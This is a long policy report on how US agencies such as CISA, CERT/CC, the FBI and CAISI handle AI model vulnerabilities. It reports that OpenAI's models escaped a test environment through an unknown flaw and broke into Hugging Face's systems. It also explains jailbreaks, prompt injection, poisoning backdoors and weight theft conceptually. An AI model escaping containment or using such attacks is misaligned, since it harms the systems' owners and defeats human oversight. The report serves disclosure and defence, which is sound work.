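# How US Agencies Respond to Security Vulnerabilities in AI Models: CISA, the FBI and the Reporting Pathways

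## What an AI model vulnerability is and who can be told of one

An AI model vulnerability is a weakness in a model, its safeguards or the software around it that lets someone make the model do what its developer or user meant to prevent. Safeguards are the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and the separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests or answers. The United States has long had a system for reporting flaws in ordinary software, centered on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Some flaws in AI models are ordinary software bugs and fit that system well. Others come from the way a model learns, and it is much less clear which public body should be told of those or what it could do about them.

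Three cases from the summer of 2026 give an idea of the range.

SGLang is a free program that companies use to run language models on their own servers. On July 30 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, published a notice about six flaws in it. Most could be exploited without a password. Several would let a stranger run commands on the server. Another would let a stranger copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that in practice are the model, if the operator had set no access keys. Anyone who finds such a flaw can tell the program's maintainers and also report it through VINCE, a web platform that Carnegie Mellon runs and CISA sponsors. CERT/CC then tries to get the maintainers to fix it. That attempt failed with SGLang, so CERT/CC published the notice without a patch, giving each flaw an identifier from CVE, the public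 catalogue of known software flaws. It advised operators to keep the program off untrusted networks and switch off functions they did not use. CERT/CC had also received no answer from the maintainers before its April notice on another SGLang flaw. This is close to the worst result the software reporting system produces, but operators still received a warning and advice on reducing the risk.

The second case is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In June, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and had apparently obtained information from it that was useful for cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this account and blames much of what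 followed on the lack of a standing process for such reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Department of Commerce, could try out the jailbreak. The Department itself could use export controls to keep the model from foreign nationals, and did so.

An AI model can also break into other people's computer systems. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the company went to law enforcement, as it would have after any break-in. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The FBI is the natural federal agency to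 handle an intrusion because it can trace an attacker and build a criminal case. It is less clear what an investigator should do when an AI model carried out the intrusion, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

### The main kinds of flaw, and which ones a patch can fix

The closest thing to an official vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory that houses CAISI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify a jailbreak as a "direct" attack, meaning the attacker is the person typing to the model. A jailbreak is universal if one technique works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and narrow if it works for only a few. An early universal jailbreak was a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could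 add to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex, to get an answer the model would otherwise have refused.

Developers can block a known jailbreak by further training or by adding a classifier, but nobody has found a way to prevent all jailbreaks. CNAS explains that a model learns where to refuse from examples, so the line between refusing and answering is always approximate, and an attacker can look for the places where it is wrong. Developers can make that search take more effort. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one of its defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. The next month the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, described a stronger automated method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within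 six hours. Tighter safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic made the safeguards on Fable 5 cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

In prompt injection, a model reads hidden or hostile text in material such as a web page or a document and follows it as an instruction. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" for instructions that the user types in.) In an indirect attack, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user, whose assistant may leak private data or carry out somebody else's task. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, much like the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Database programmers learned to keep commands and data apart, but language models have no equally clean separation, so a developer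 can fix a product, for example by removing its access to email, and leave the model as vulnerable as before. For direct attacks, the NIST taxonomy suggests designing a system on the assumption that the model can and will misbehave if an attacker reaches it, and this advice suits indirect attacks just as well.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants or alters material that a developer will use for training, for instance by buying lapsed web addresses on a published list of training sources. This can create a backdoor, a word or phrase that makes the finished model drop its safeguards. Developers can prevent some poisoning by checking that downloaded data matches what the publisher released. A poisoned model is hard to fix after training, because poisoned examples are very hard to spot in a large collection, and researchers have built backdoored models that kept their backdoors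 through later safety training.

An attacker can steal model weights through an ordinary break-in, as the SGLang flaw would have allowed, or gradually, by sending the model many crafted queries and working out its internals from the answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial models with such queries, which is far less than the whole model. A patch fixes the flaw, but the developer cannot recall weights that have already been stolen. Whoever holds them can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

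The last item on the list is ordinary software bugs. AI systems are software, so they have the same kinds of bugs, including those in any outside components they rely on. A patch can fix these bugs as it would in other software.

### Why a jailbreak does not behave like a software bug

A software bug normally produces the same failure whenever the program gets the same input. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a jailbreak may work on one try in three or one in three hundred. A useful report therefore has to include how often the technique worked, on which requests and with what settings, because a developer who tries it twice and sees two refusals has learned little about whether it works.

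Companies' own rules reflect this difficulty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times but listed them as eligible only three times. Vendors that rejected some AI flaws said that they could not reproduce them reliably, that they could not fix them directly, or that the model was behaving as expected. One reason Google gave for rejecting jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. By contrast, nine of the ten mentions of model extraction (the query-by-query theft described above) and ten of the fourteen mentions of prompt injection listed the flaw as eligible. These are small numbers from 2025, but the pattern makes sense from a company's point of view,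 because theft hurts the company and prompt injection hurts its customer, while a jailbreak may hurt a third party.

The same jailbreak may also work on many models. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can develop a technique on a model whose weights are public and then use it against closed ones. When CERT/CC handles a software flaw, it needs to know which products contain the faulty code, and it can usually find out. The only way to know which models a jailbreak affects is to try it on each one, and the result can change with the next update. A notice also can't identify the affected systems by version number, because one model may have different safeguards in different products, and a developer that hosts its own model can change a classifier overnight without users noticing.

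The harm also depends on what the model can do. A technique that gets a weak model to talk about hacking produces roughly what a search engine would. The same technique, used on a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws, may let someone carry out an attack they could not have managed alone. An unchanged jailbreak can therefore become more serious when the model improves.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that federal law defines a "security vulnerability" as any feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability just as broadly, as any behaviour of a product that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A jailbreak fits both definitions fairly well if a model's refusal counts as a security control, and CISA lists AI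 among the technologies its programme covers. But the programme's procedure ends by giving users time to apply a fix before the flaw is made public, which doesn't suit hosted models because only the developer can fix them.

### Incidents, and flaws that AI finds

A vulnerability is a flaw that makes harm possible, while an incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised access has occurred. SGLang's six flaws were vulnerabilities, and the CERT/CC notice reported no attack that used them. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident. The difference affects where a report goes, because a coordinator wants to hear of a flaw before anyone uses it, whereas an investigator needs an incident to investigate.

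*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, divides AI incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. The slides list prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft as attacks. They list criminals using a model to help build a weapon, or a state using one to run hacking operations, as misuse. A jailbreak can belong to both categories, because the technique is an attack on the model and any resulting harm is misuse.

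The Hugging Face case also involved an AI-found flaw, which is a flaw in ordinary software that an AI model discovered. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Because the repair has to be made in the software, a report of the flaw can follow the same route as the SGLang report, whether a person or a machine found it. AI changes how many such reports arrive and how quickly attackers can find the same flaws. An agency that is well prepared for AI-found flaws may still not know how to handle a jailbreak.

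### Who can act on a report

Six bodies come up again and again, with four kinds of power between them.

| Body | Kind of power | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Coordinate | Takes reports, works with the maker on a fix and publishes advisories. It cannot order a private company to repair a model. |
| CERT/CC | Coordinate | Does similar work from Carnegie Mellon University with CISA's backing, and can publish when a maker does not respond. |
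| FBI | Investigate | Treats intrusions as crimes. A flaw that nobody has exploited gives it little to work on. |
| CAISI | Test | Examines models before and after release, by agreement with their developers. |
| NSA (National Security Agency) | Test | Has the hacking expertise to judge what a jailbroken model would add to an attacker's abilities, and does most of its work in secret. |
| BIS (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Forbid | Runs export controls for the Department of Commerce, and through them can restrict foreign access to a model. |

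CAISI is the closest thing to an official place to report a jailbreak. The Secretary of Commerce has made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can see what the models would do for someone who bypassed them. This arrangement is voluntary, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. It also reports that CAISI played only a marginal part in the Fable 5 decision. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House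 Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that month that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

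## Before 2024: how CISA and the FBI handle software flaws and intrusions

CISA and the FBI had spent years handling security problems in ordinary software before they received reports about AI models. CISA helps the people who make and run computer systems, while the FBI investigates those who attack them. Most of their procedures from that period, and the laws behind them, are still in force, some with revisions from 2026.

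### From a report to a public notice

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishing once a fix or some other protection is ready. People in the field used to call this "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says CERT/CC dropped the phrase because nobody could agree on what "responsible" required. Makers thought it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders thought it irresponsible to take so long to produce one.

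CISA acts as a coordinator, a neutral body that connects the finder with the makers affected. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* has five steps:

1. Collection. CISA takes in reports from outside, finds flaws through its own analysts and watches public sources. Staff check that the flaw seems to exist and that nobody has reported it already, then log it.
2. Analysis. CISA and the vendor (the maker of the product) work out the technical cause and how much risk it carries.
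3. Mitigation coordination. The vendor develops a patch or update, and CISA keeps working with it until one is ready.
4. Application of mitigation. Where it can, CISA arranges for users to have time to get the fix, test it and install it before the public hears of the flaw.
5. Disclosure. CISA publishes an advisory, aiming for the vendor and the finder to publish at the same moment.

For ordinary IT products, coordination happens in VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform where the finder, vendor and coordinator can discuss a case together. Finders can sign up under a made-up name, though CISA warns that anonymity limits how much they can take part in the discussion. If they use their real name, CISA gives it to the vendor unless they object. CISA tells finders when the status of a case changes significantly, but it does not pass on what the vendor told it in confidence.

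During this process the flaw normally gets a CVE identifier, made up of the letters "CVE", a year and a serial number, so that a hospital's scanning tool, a vendor's release notes and a government warning can all refer to the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. CISA helps oversee these authorities and, as the authority of last resort, assigns numbers to flaws that people report to it. Most leading AI models are hosted services. CERT/CC notes that the operator of a hosted service can fix a flaw in place, and that public disclosure of such flaws is less common.

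CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which it set up in November 2021. Under the original rules, a flaw needed a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that somebody had used it in an attack, and a clear remedy such as an update to be listed. A jailbreak could easily meet the evidence requirement but would usually lack a CVE identifier and a clear remedy.

If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Active attacks or a serious threat to public safety can change the timetable.

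### One flaw in SGLang, from report to notice

CVE-2026-3059 is a flaw in SGLang, a free program for running language models on a company's own servers. It was one of three flaws in a single case, and CERT/CC had trouble with SGLang's maintainers from the beginning.

An optional part of the program, used to generate images and other media, accepted network messages and opened them with pickle, a format the programming language Python uses to store objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out. Anyone who could reach that part of the program could therefore run commands on the server without a password. Companies that used SGLang only for text, its default setting, were not exposed.

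Igor Stepansky, a researcher at the cloud security company Orca Security, found the flaw on February 4, 2026, and reported it privately that day to CERT/CC and, through the code-hosting site GitHub, to the maintainers. On February 9 CERT/CC opened a case and invited the maintainers to join it. The next day it set the publication date for March 26, 45 days after the case opened. It wrote to the maintainers directly on February 17 and got no reply. On February 23 the flaw received its CVE identifier, and CERT/CC planned to ask CISA for help. CISA also got no reply from the maintainers.

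Christopher Cullen, the CERT/CC researcher coordinating the case, then wrote a patch, which is not one of the five steps. It went to the maintainers through GitHub on March 3. The patch made the vulnerable part accept connections only from its own machine by default, and it began moving the program from pickle to a safer format, msgpack. Cullen also found the third flaw during this work. The maintainers did not adopt the patch.

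CERT/CC published its notice on March 12, two weeks before its planned date, and advised keeping SGLang off untrusted networks. Orca had seen no attacks using the flaws, so the flaws did not qualify for the catalogue. On April 7, CERT/CC updated the notice to say that SGLang version 0.5.10 fixed them.

Five weeks of private messages had produced nothing, but a fix arrived within four weeks of the public notice. This is only one case, and the maintainers never gave an explanation, but results like it make coordinators insist on keeping the right to publish. CERT/CC published a notice on a different flaw in April, followed by *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) in May and *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) in July. The May and July notices appeared without a patch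 or a reply from the maintainers. The six flaws of July 30 brought the total to 14 flaws in five notices in under five months. By then, CERT/CC wrote, the maintainers had started replacing pickle with msgpack, as Cullen had proposed in March, though a risky pickle setting was still on by default.

The threat of publication is the only real pressure a coordinator has. It works here because operators run SGLang themselves and can close a network port while they wait for a fix. A detailed notice about a jailbreak of a hosted model would give attackers the technique and give users nothing to install. If an AI developer did not respond, a coordinator would have much more reason to hesitate before publishing on day 45.

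### Whether the law covers a jailbreak

CISA's legal basis for this work is two provisions in section 659 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*. Paragraph (c)(12), which Congress added in January 2021, makes CISA responsible for finding and receiving information, for a "cybersecurity purpose", about flaws "relating to critical infrastructure". Subsection (n), first passed in 2015 under a different letter, allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to develop and follow departmental policies for coordinating disclosures. Those policies govern the department's own conduct and put no duty on vendors.

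Section 650(25), part of the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), defines a security vulnerability as anything about a product or procedure that could help bring about "the defeat of a security control". A jailbreak defeats a model's refusal, so whether this definition covers jailbreaks depends on whether the refusal is a security control. Section 650(24) defines security controls more narrowly, as those that protect against an unauthorised effort to harm the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of an information system or its information".

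If a prompt injection makes an email assistant forward its user's messages to a stranger, it has defeated a safeguard that protected the user's private information. The definition clearly covers this case.

If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, no computer is harmed, the model still works normally, and nobody's data has leaked. The refusal was meant to protect people, while the definition is about protecting systems and information. It seems strained to argue that the instructions are information in the system that the refusal kept confidential, since a model learns most of what it knows from public text.

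A jailbreak that gets a model to help with hacking may involve a security vulnerability in the legal sense. The definition refers to "an information system", which need not be the system that contains the security control, and a model's refusal to write attack code protects other people's networks from unauthorised efforts to damage them. On this reading, the Fable 5 jailbreak, which worried officials because it might aid cyberattacks, involved a security vulnerability, but a jailbreak for chemical weapons would not. This distinction is odd, because the chemical weapons jailbreak could easily be more dangerous. CISA's description of its disclosure programme does not make the distinction.

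Section 650(8) excludes from "cybersecurity threat" any action that solely breaks a consumer service's terms, and a person who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account may have done nothing else wrong. The exclusion probably doesn't take jailbreaks out of CISA's reach, because paragraph (c)(12) requires a "cybersecurity purpose", which under section 650(6) can be protecting against either a threat or a security vulnerability. The definition of a vulnerability doesn't exclude terms-of-service violations.

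The limit to critical infrastructure matters more in practice. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The government divides these systems into 16 sectors, such as energy, banking and healthcare, and AI is not one of them. A flaw in a model that a hospital or power company relies on clearly relates to a sector, and "relating to" is broad enough to cover shared software such as SGLang. A jailbreak of a consumer chatbot is harder to include unless the output could be used against critical infrastructure, as in the hacking case. CISA can therefore justify giving most jailbreak reports a low priority. The reporter could not challenge that choice, because section 659(g) leaves CISA's help to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion".

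### What CISA cannot order

Congress wrote the main limit into the 2014 law that created the programme and repeated it in 2021. Neither law lets Homeland Security regulate the cybersecurity of private critical infrastructure or requires private companies to follow CISA's recommendations. If CISA told an AI developer to repair or withdraw a model, the developer could keep selling it unchanged.

CISA can give orders, but only to federal civilian agencies. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security defines a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency". The Code excludes national security systems, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are responsible for their own systems.

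CISA (2026) announced its current patching directive, BOD 26-04, on June 10. It replaces the 2021 directive that set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Agencies now weigh whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give. The worst cases have a three-day deadline, whereas previous deadlines averaged two to three weeks. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, describes the worst cases as flaws that meet all four conditions, but according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), three are enough.

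CISA's Chris Butera said the deadlines are short because new AI models may help attackers find and exploit flaws before agencies patch them. He expects agencies to cope, because at one agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next routine update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted in a LinkedIn post quoted by Federal News Network that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline today. In October, CISA set a similar deadline for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

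Directives reach some companies indirectly. BOD 26-04 does not bind contractors, but Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* explains that agencies have to review their contracts so that the companies running their systems can keep up with its requirements. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, responded by making its new rules on handling flaws mandatory from December 7, 2026. An AI developer that sells to the government through the cloud could be affected by both.

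Homeland Security can also order agencies to stop using a product. In September 2017 it directed them to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in early 2024 CISA gave them about two days to disconnect certain remote-access devices made by Ivanti. Private customers could keep using both. The same power would let CISA order civilian agencies to remove a jailbroken model from their systems, which is about as close as it can come to withdrawing one.

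Everyone else gets only advice, which has a poor record of getting flaws fixed. In comments reported by CyberScoop, CISA officials cited Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so was 43 days. Attackers are known to be using these flaws, and a patch is usually available.

CISA's subpoena power is too narrow to fill the gap. Under section 659(p), CISA must already have found an internet-connected system with a specific flaw, believe that the flaw relates to critical infrastructure, and be unable to identify the system's owner. It can then require a third party, typically an internet provider, to hand over the basic subscriber details needed to identify the owner. Each subpoena covers at most 20 devices or systems and cannot cover home equipment, and CISA must first coordinate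 with the Justice Department and the FBI. It must notify the owner within seven days, but CISA's *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena* states that the owner does not have to fix anything. CISA might use this power to find the operator of an exposed SGLang server at a water company. It could not use it to make an AI developer hand over test results or explain how a jailbreak works. The U.S. Code contains a second subpoena power, but it is for mandatory incident reporting.

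### The 2026 guide for companies

Since CISA cannot compel vendors, it tries to persuade them to run good disclosure programmes. It published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) on July 15, jointly with the NSA and the Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity bodies. The document is the best current statement of good practice. It is addressed to online service providers as well as software makers, so it applies to companies that host AI models.

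The agencies want every supplier to publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what testing it allows. The policy should be open to anyone and have as wide a scope as possible. Suppliers should acknowledge a report quickly, for instance within two or three business days, set time limits for repair and publication, and assign a CVE identifier even to flaws their own staff found. The agencies also warn against long periods of secrecy, because attackers may discover the same flaw independently and secrets shared among many people tend to leak. A company without the staff for this can let CISA or another national body deal with researchers on its behalf. Jamison (2026) adds in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, which covers the guide's release, that CISA had also given researchers more ways to report flaws for its catalogue.

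The agencies also recommend a "safe harbor", a promise in the policy that the supplier will treat good-faith research as authorised and will not sue over it. Researchers have faced legal threats for this work. The agencies mention the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and offer sample wording that a supplier can adapt with its lawyers.

The guide does not discuss AI models, and some of its advice fits them badly. Its list of things a supplier may forbid includes repeated access to a system and brute-force attacks, which try to get in by making many guesses. But a tester may have to try a jailbreak hundreds of times to establish how often it works. The agencies also ask researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it. That limit is clear for a stolen password but much less clear for a forbidden answer, where the tester may not know whether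 to stop at the first sentence. A company that copied the guide word for word could ban research it needs.

Other parts apply very well to AI models. The agencies tell suppliers not to require people who find flaws to keep quiet about them, and not to make "silent fixes", which repair a flaw without disclosing it. If an AI developer tightens a classifier without saying so, another company whose model has the same weakness learns nothing from the fix.

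### What the FBI can do, and when

The FBI investigates computer intrusions mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. § 1030). The act makes it a crime to take information from a computer by entering it without authorisation or going beyond one's authorisation, to damage a computer by sending it malicious code, and to extort money by threatening such damage. It applies to "protected computers", which in practice means almost anything connected to the internet.

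In July 2016, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41, which divided responsibility for responding to major cyber incidents. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the "threat response", which means collecting evidence, identifying the attacker, connecting related cases and disrupting the operation. Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads the "asset response", which means helping victims protect their systems, limiting the damage and finding others who may be at risk. The Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. Congress later wrote CISA's role into section 659(f). A victim can call either the FBI or CISA, and under the directive the first agency to hear of an incident is expected to bring in the others.

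People mainly reach the FBI through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) or a local field office. IC3 has a web form that anyone can fill in, and analysts pass complaints on to investigators. It received more than 850,000 complaints in 2024, many of them about fraud. The form has fields for the victim, the money lost and the suspect, so a researcher reporting a new jailbreak would have to leave much of it blank. A company is usually better off calling its local field office during a break-in, because the office has agents who specialise in intrusions. They can preserve logs as evidence, obtain warrants for an attacker's accounts and work with foreign police.

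Courts have also allowed the FBI to access private computers remotely. Since December 2016, the federal rules of criminal procedure have let a single judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. In early 2021 hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. That April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete the shells from hundreds of American servers without asking the owners first. The FBI copied each shell as evidence and then sent it a command to delete itself. It did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so servers remained vulnerable if their owners did nothing afterwards. An operation announced in January 2024 removed malware used by Chinese state hackers from hundreds of home and small-office routers, but it also left the underlying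 weakness in place.

So even the FBI's most intrusive tool targets what the attacker left behind and leaves repairing the product to others. It also requires a search warrant, which a judge will not issue without probable cause of a crime. The FBI's guidelines let agents make a limited "assessment" with little evidence, but a full investigation requires specific facts suggesting a crime or a threat to national security. If nobody has used a flaw, there is no victim or suspect, and agents can do little more than warn possible targets or pass the report to CISA. Under Directive 41, a "cyber incident" can include a vulnerability that somebody could exploit, but the FBI's role is still to pursue whoever is behind the threat.

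It may be unclear whether a jailbreak is a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing parts they are entitled to enter. A subscriber who types a jailbreak prompt into their own account is using the part of the system they paid for, and the model keeps working for everybody else. A prosecutor would struggle to call that hacking, although breaking into the server that holds the model would plainly be hacking. Prompt injection is closer to an ordinary intrusion when it gives a stranger access to someone's private messages.

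Once someone uses a jailbroken model to commit a crime, the FBI can get a warrant for the developer's records of the account, which may include the prompts, and use them to trace the person, though the harm has probably happened by then.

### When the government keeps a flaw secret

Someone who finds a software flaw might reasonably worry about reporting it to the government, because American intelligence agencies and investigators use such flaws to get into other people's systems. A flaw stops being useful to them once the vendor patches it. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it secret.

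The White House published the rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret in a charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other members, including the FBI, the CIA and Homeland Security. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has a few days to say so. If the agencies disagree, a board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, how much damage it could do, and how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Each year it reviews the flaws it has decided to keep secret.

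Keeping a software flaw secret can put the public at risk. For years the NSA held a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it exploited with a tool called EternalBlue. It told Microsoft in early 2017, after learning that somebody had stolen its tools, and Microsoft released a patch that March. The tool leaked in April. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, shutting down computers in British hospitals that had not yet installed the patch. The argument for keeping flaws secret is that spying and some criminal investigations depend on them, and that if the United States disclosed every flaw, adversaries would still have tools it had given up. Outsiders have difficulty judging this balance because the available figures are incomplete. Intelligence officials reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had kept back in earlier years,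 but they did not report how many it still held.

Section 5.4 of the charter exempts flaws reported to CISA through its disclosure programme, which gives researchers a good reason to report there first. The exemption is for flaws that the finder and the agency intend to disclose quickly, and it does not cover those that the NSA or the FBI discovers on its own. Agencies can also bypass the process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought only the use of the method, not the technical details.

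A jailbreak would probably not go through the process. The charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features to make it behave in non-standard ways, which fairly describes many jailbreaks. If the exclusion applies, an intelligence agency that found a universal jailbreak for a commercial model would not have to submit it to the board, and the developer might never learn of it.

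## 2024 to January 2025: CISA's first plan for AI security reports

In 2024 CISA set out to write a separate procedure for security problems in AI systems. It assigned the work to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its channel for planning and sharing information with companies. JCDC formed a group called JCDC.AI, made up of AI developers, firms that sell security for AI, and operators of critical infrastructure. The group ran two exercises and published a playbook in January 2025. During the same period, the Biden White House and several researchers worked on the related problem of how the government would find out that a new model could do something dangerous. Little of either effort was still visible by late 2026.

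### The exercises in Reston and San Francisco

On June 13, 2024, more than 50 people from government and industry spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, responding to an imaginary cyberattack. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through whom they would call and what they would do as the organisers describe an unfolding incident. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Cisco and IBM, along with smaller firms that specialise in securing AI, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The government participants included the FBI, the NSA, the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CISA's list does not include the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, although it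 was the one federal office set up to test AI models.

CISA's announcement described the scenario only as a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. The agency later listed the scenario itself among the resources on its web page about both exercises, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Clayton Romans, JCDC's associate director, said the Reston exercise dealt with "threats we are seeing now", according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

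Scale AI, which supplies training data and testing to AI developers, hosted the second exercise at its San Francisco headquarters in September, and more than 90 people attended. The scenario was an AI security incident aimed at financial services, and banks and other financial firms joined the technology companies. CISA also used the exercise to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own systems.

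The exercises exposed some basic gaps. Romans told Axios that the Reston exercise had helped CISA learn whom to contact at companies when an AI incident happens, and had helped companies learn whom to contact in government. Companies were also nervous about sharing confidential information. Eric Wenger of Cisco said in Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* that he valued the exercises because companies could meet officials in person and judge how they would use the information.

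In *Thoughts*, a participant blogging as josephtlucas praised CISA's handling of the exercise but doubted that a lack of reporting channels was the real problem. The blogger argued that companies keep quiet because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits, and that one large group makes this worse because its members may be each other's customers, suppliers and competitors. The Justice Department and the Pentagon also have very different missions, so a company might be willing to tell one but not the other. The blogger also asked whether an "AI security incident" differs much from any other kind, and suspected that banks and hospitals could adapt their existing procedures.

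That seems right for an attack on a bank through its AI system, which is roughly what the San Francisco group rehearsed. It is less convincing for a jailbreak, where nobody has broken into anything and the weakness is in what the model has learned to refuse. CISA's stated objectives for the exercises refer to cyber incidents involving AI systems and do not mention jailbreaks.

### What CISA asks for in the playbook

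CISA published the playbook on January 14, 2025. Contributors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. CISA said about 150 specialists in total took part in the two exercises.

The playbook covers cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, along with attempted attacks, scanning and suspicious activity. CISA also encourages companies to share trends and assessments before anything goes wrong. The playbook is voluntary and mainly for JCDC's partner companies, but anyone can email a report to the same address.

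CISA left out fairness and ethics, as well as "AI safety", which its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), a fact sheet with a checklist for people submitting reports, defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. CISA says people who come across such risks should deal with them promptly under their own procedures. Excluding safety is strange for a cybersecurity agency, because an attack on a hospital's computers threatens lives too. CISA presumably meant to separate attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems do, but a jailbreak can involve both.

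The checklist has nine headings. The right-hand column below shows what someone could enter under each for a newly discovered jailbreak that nobody has misused yet.

| Heading | What CISA asks for | What a jailbreak reporter could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether it is an incident, an attempt or a vulnerability; a CVE identifier if there is one; how reliable the information is | A vulnerability, almost certainly without a CVE identifier |
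| First detection | How the attacker got in, network addresses, file fingerprints, times | Very little |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Known flaws under attack, critical flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, attack methods already public | The jailbreak, if the reporter considers it critical |
| Affected AI systems | Model name, version and developer, connected software, any agents in use | The name and developer, and perhaps the version |
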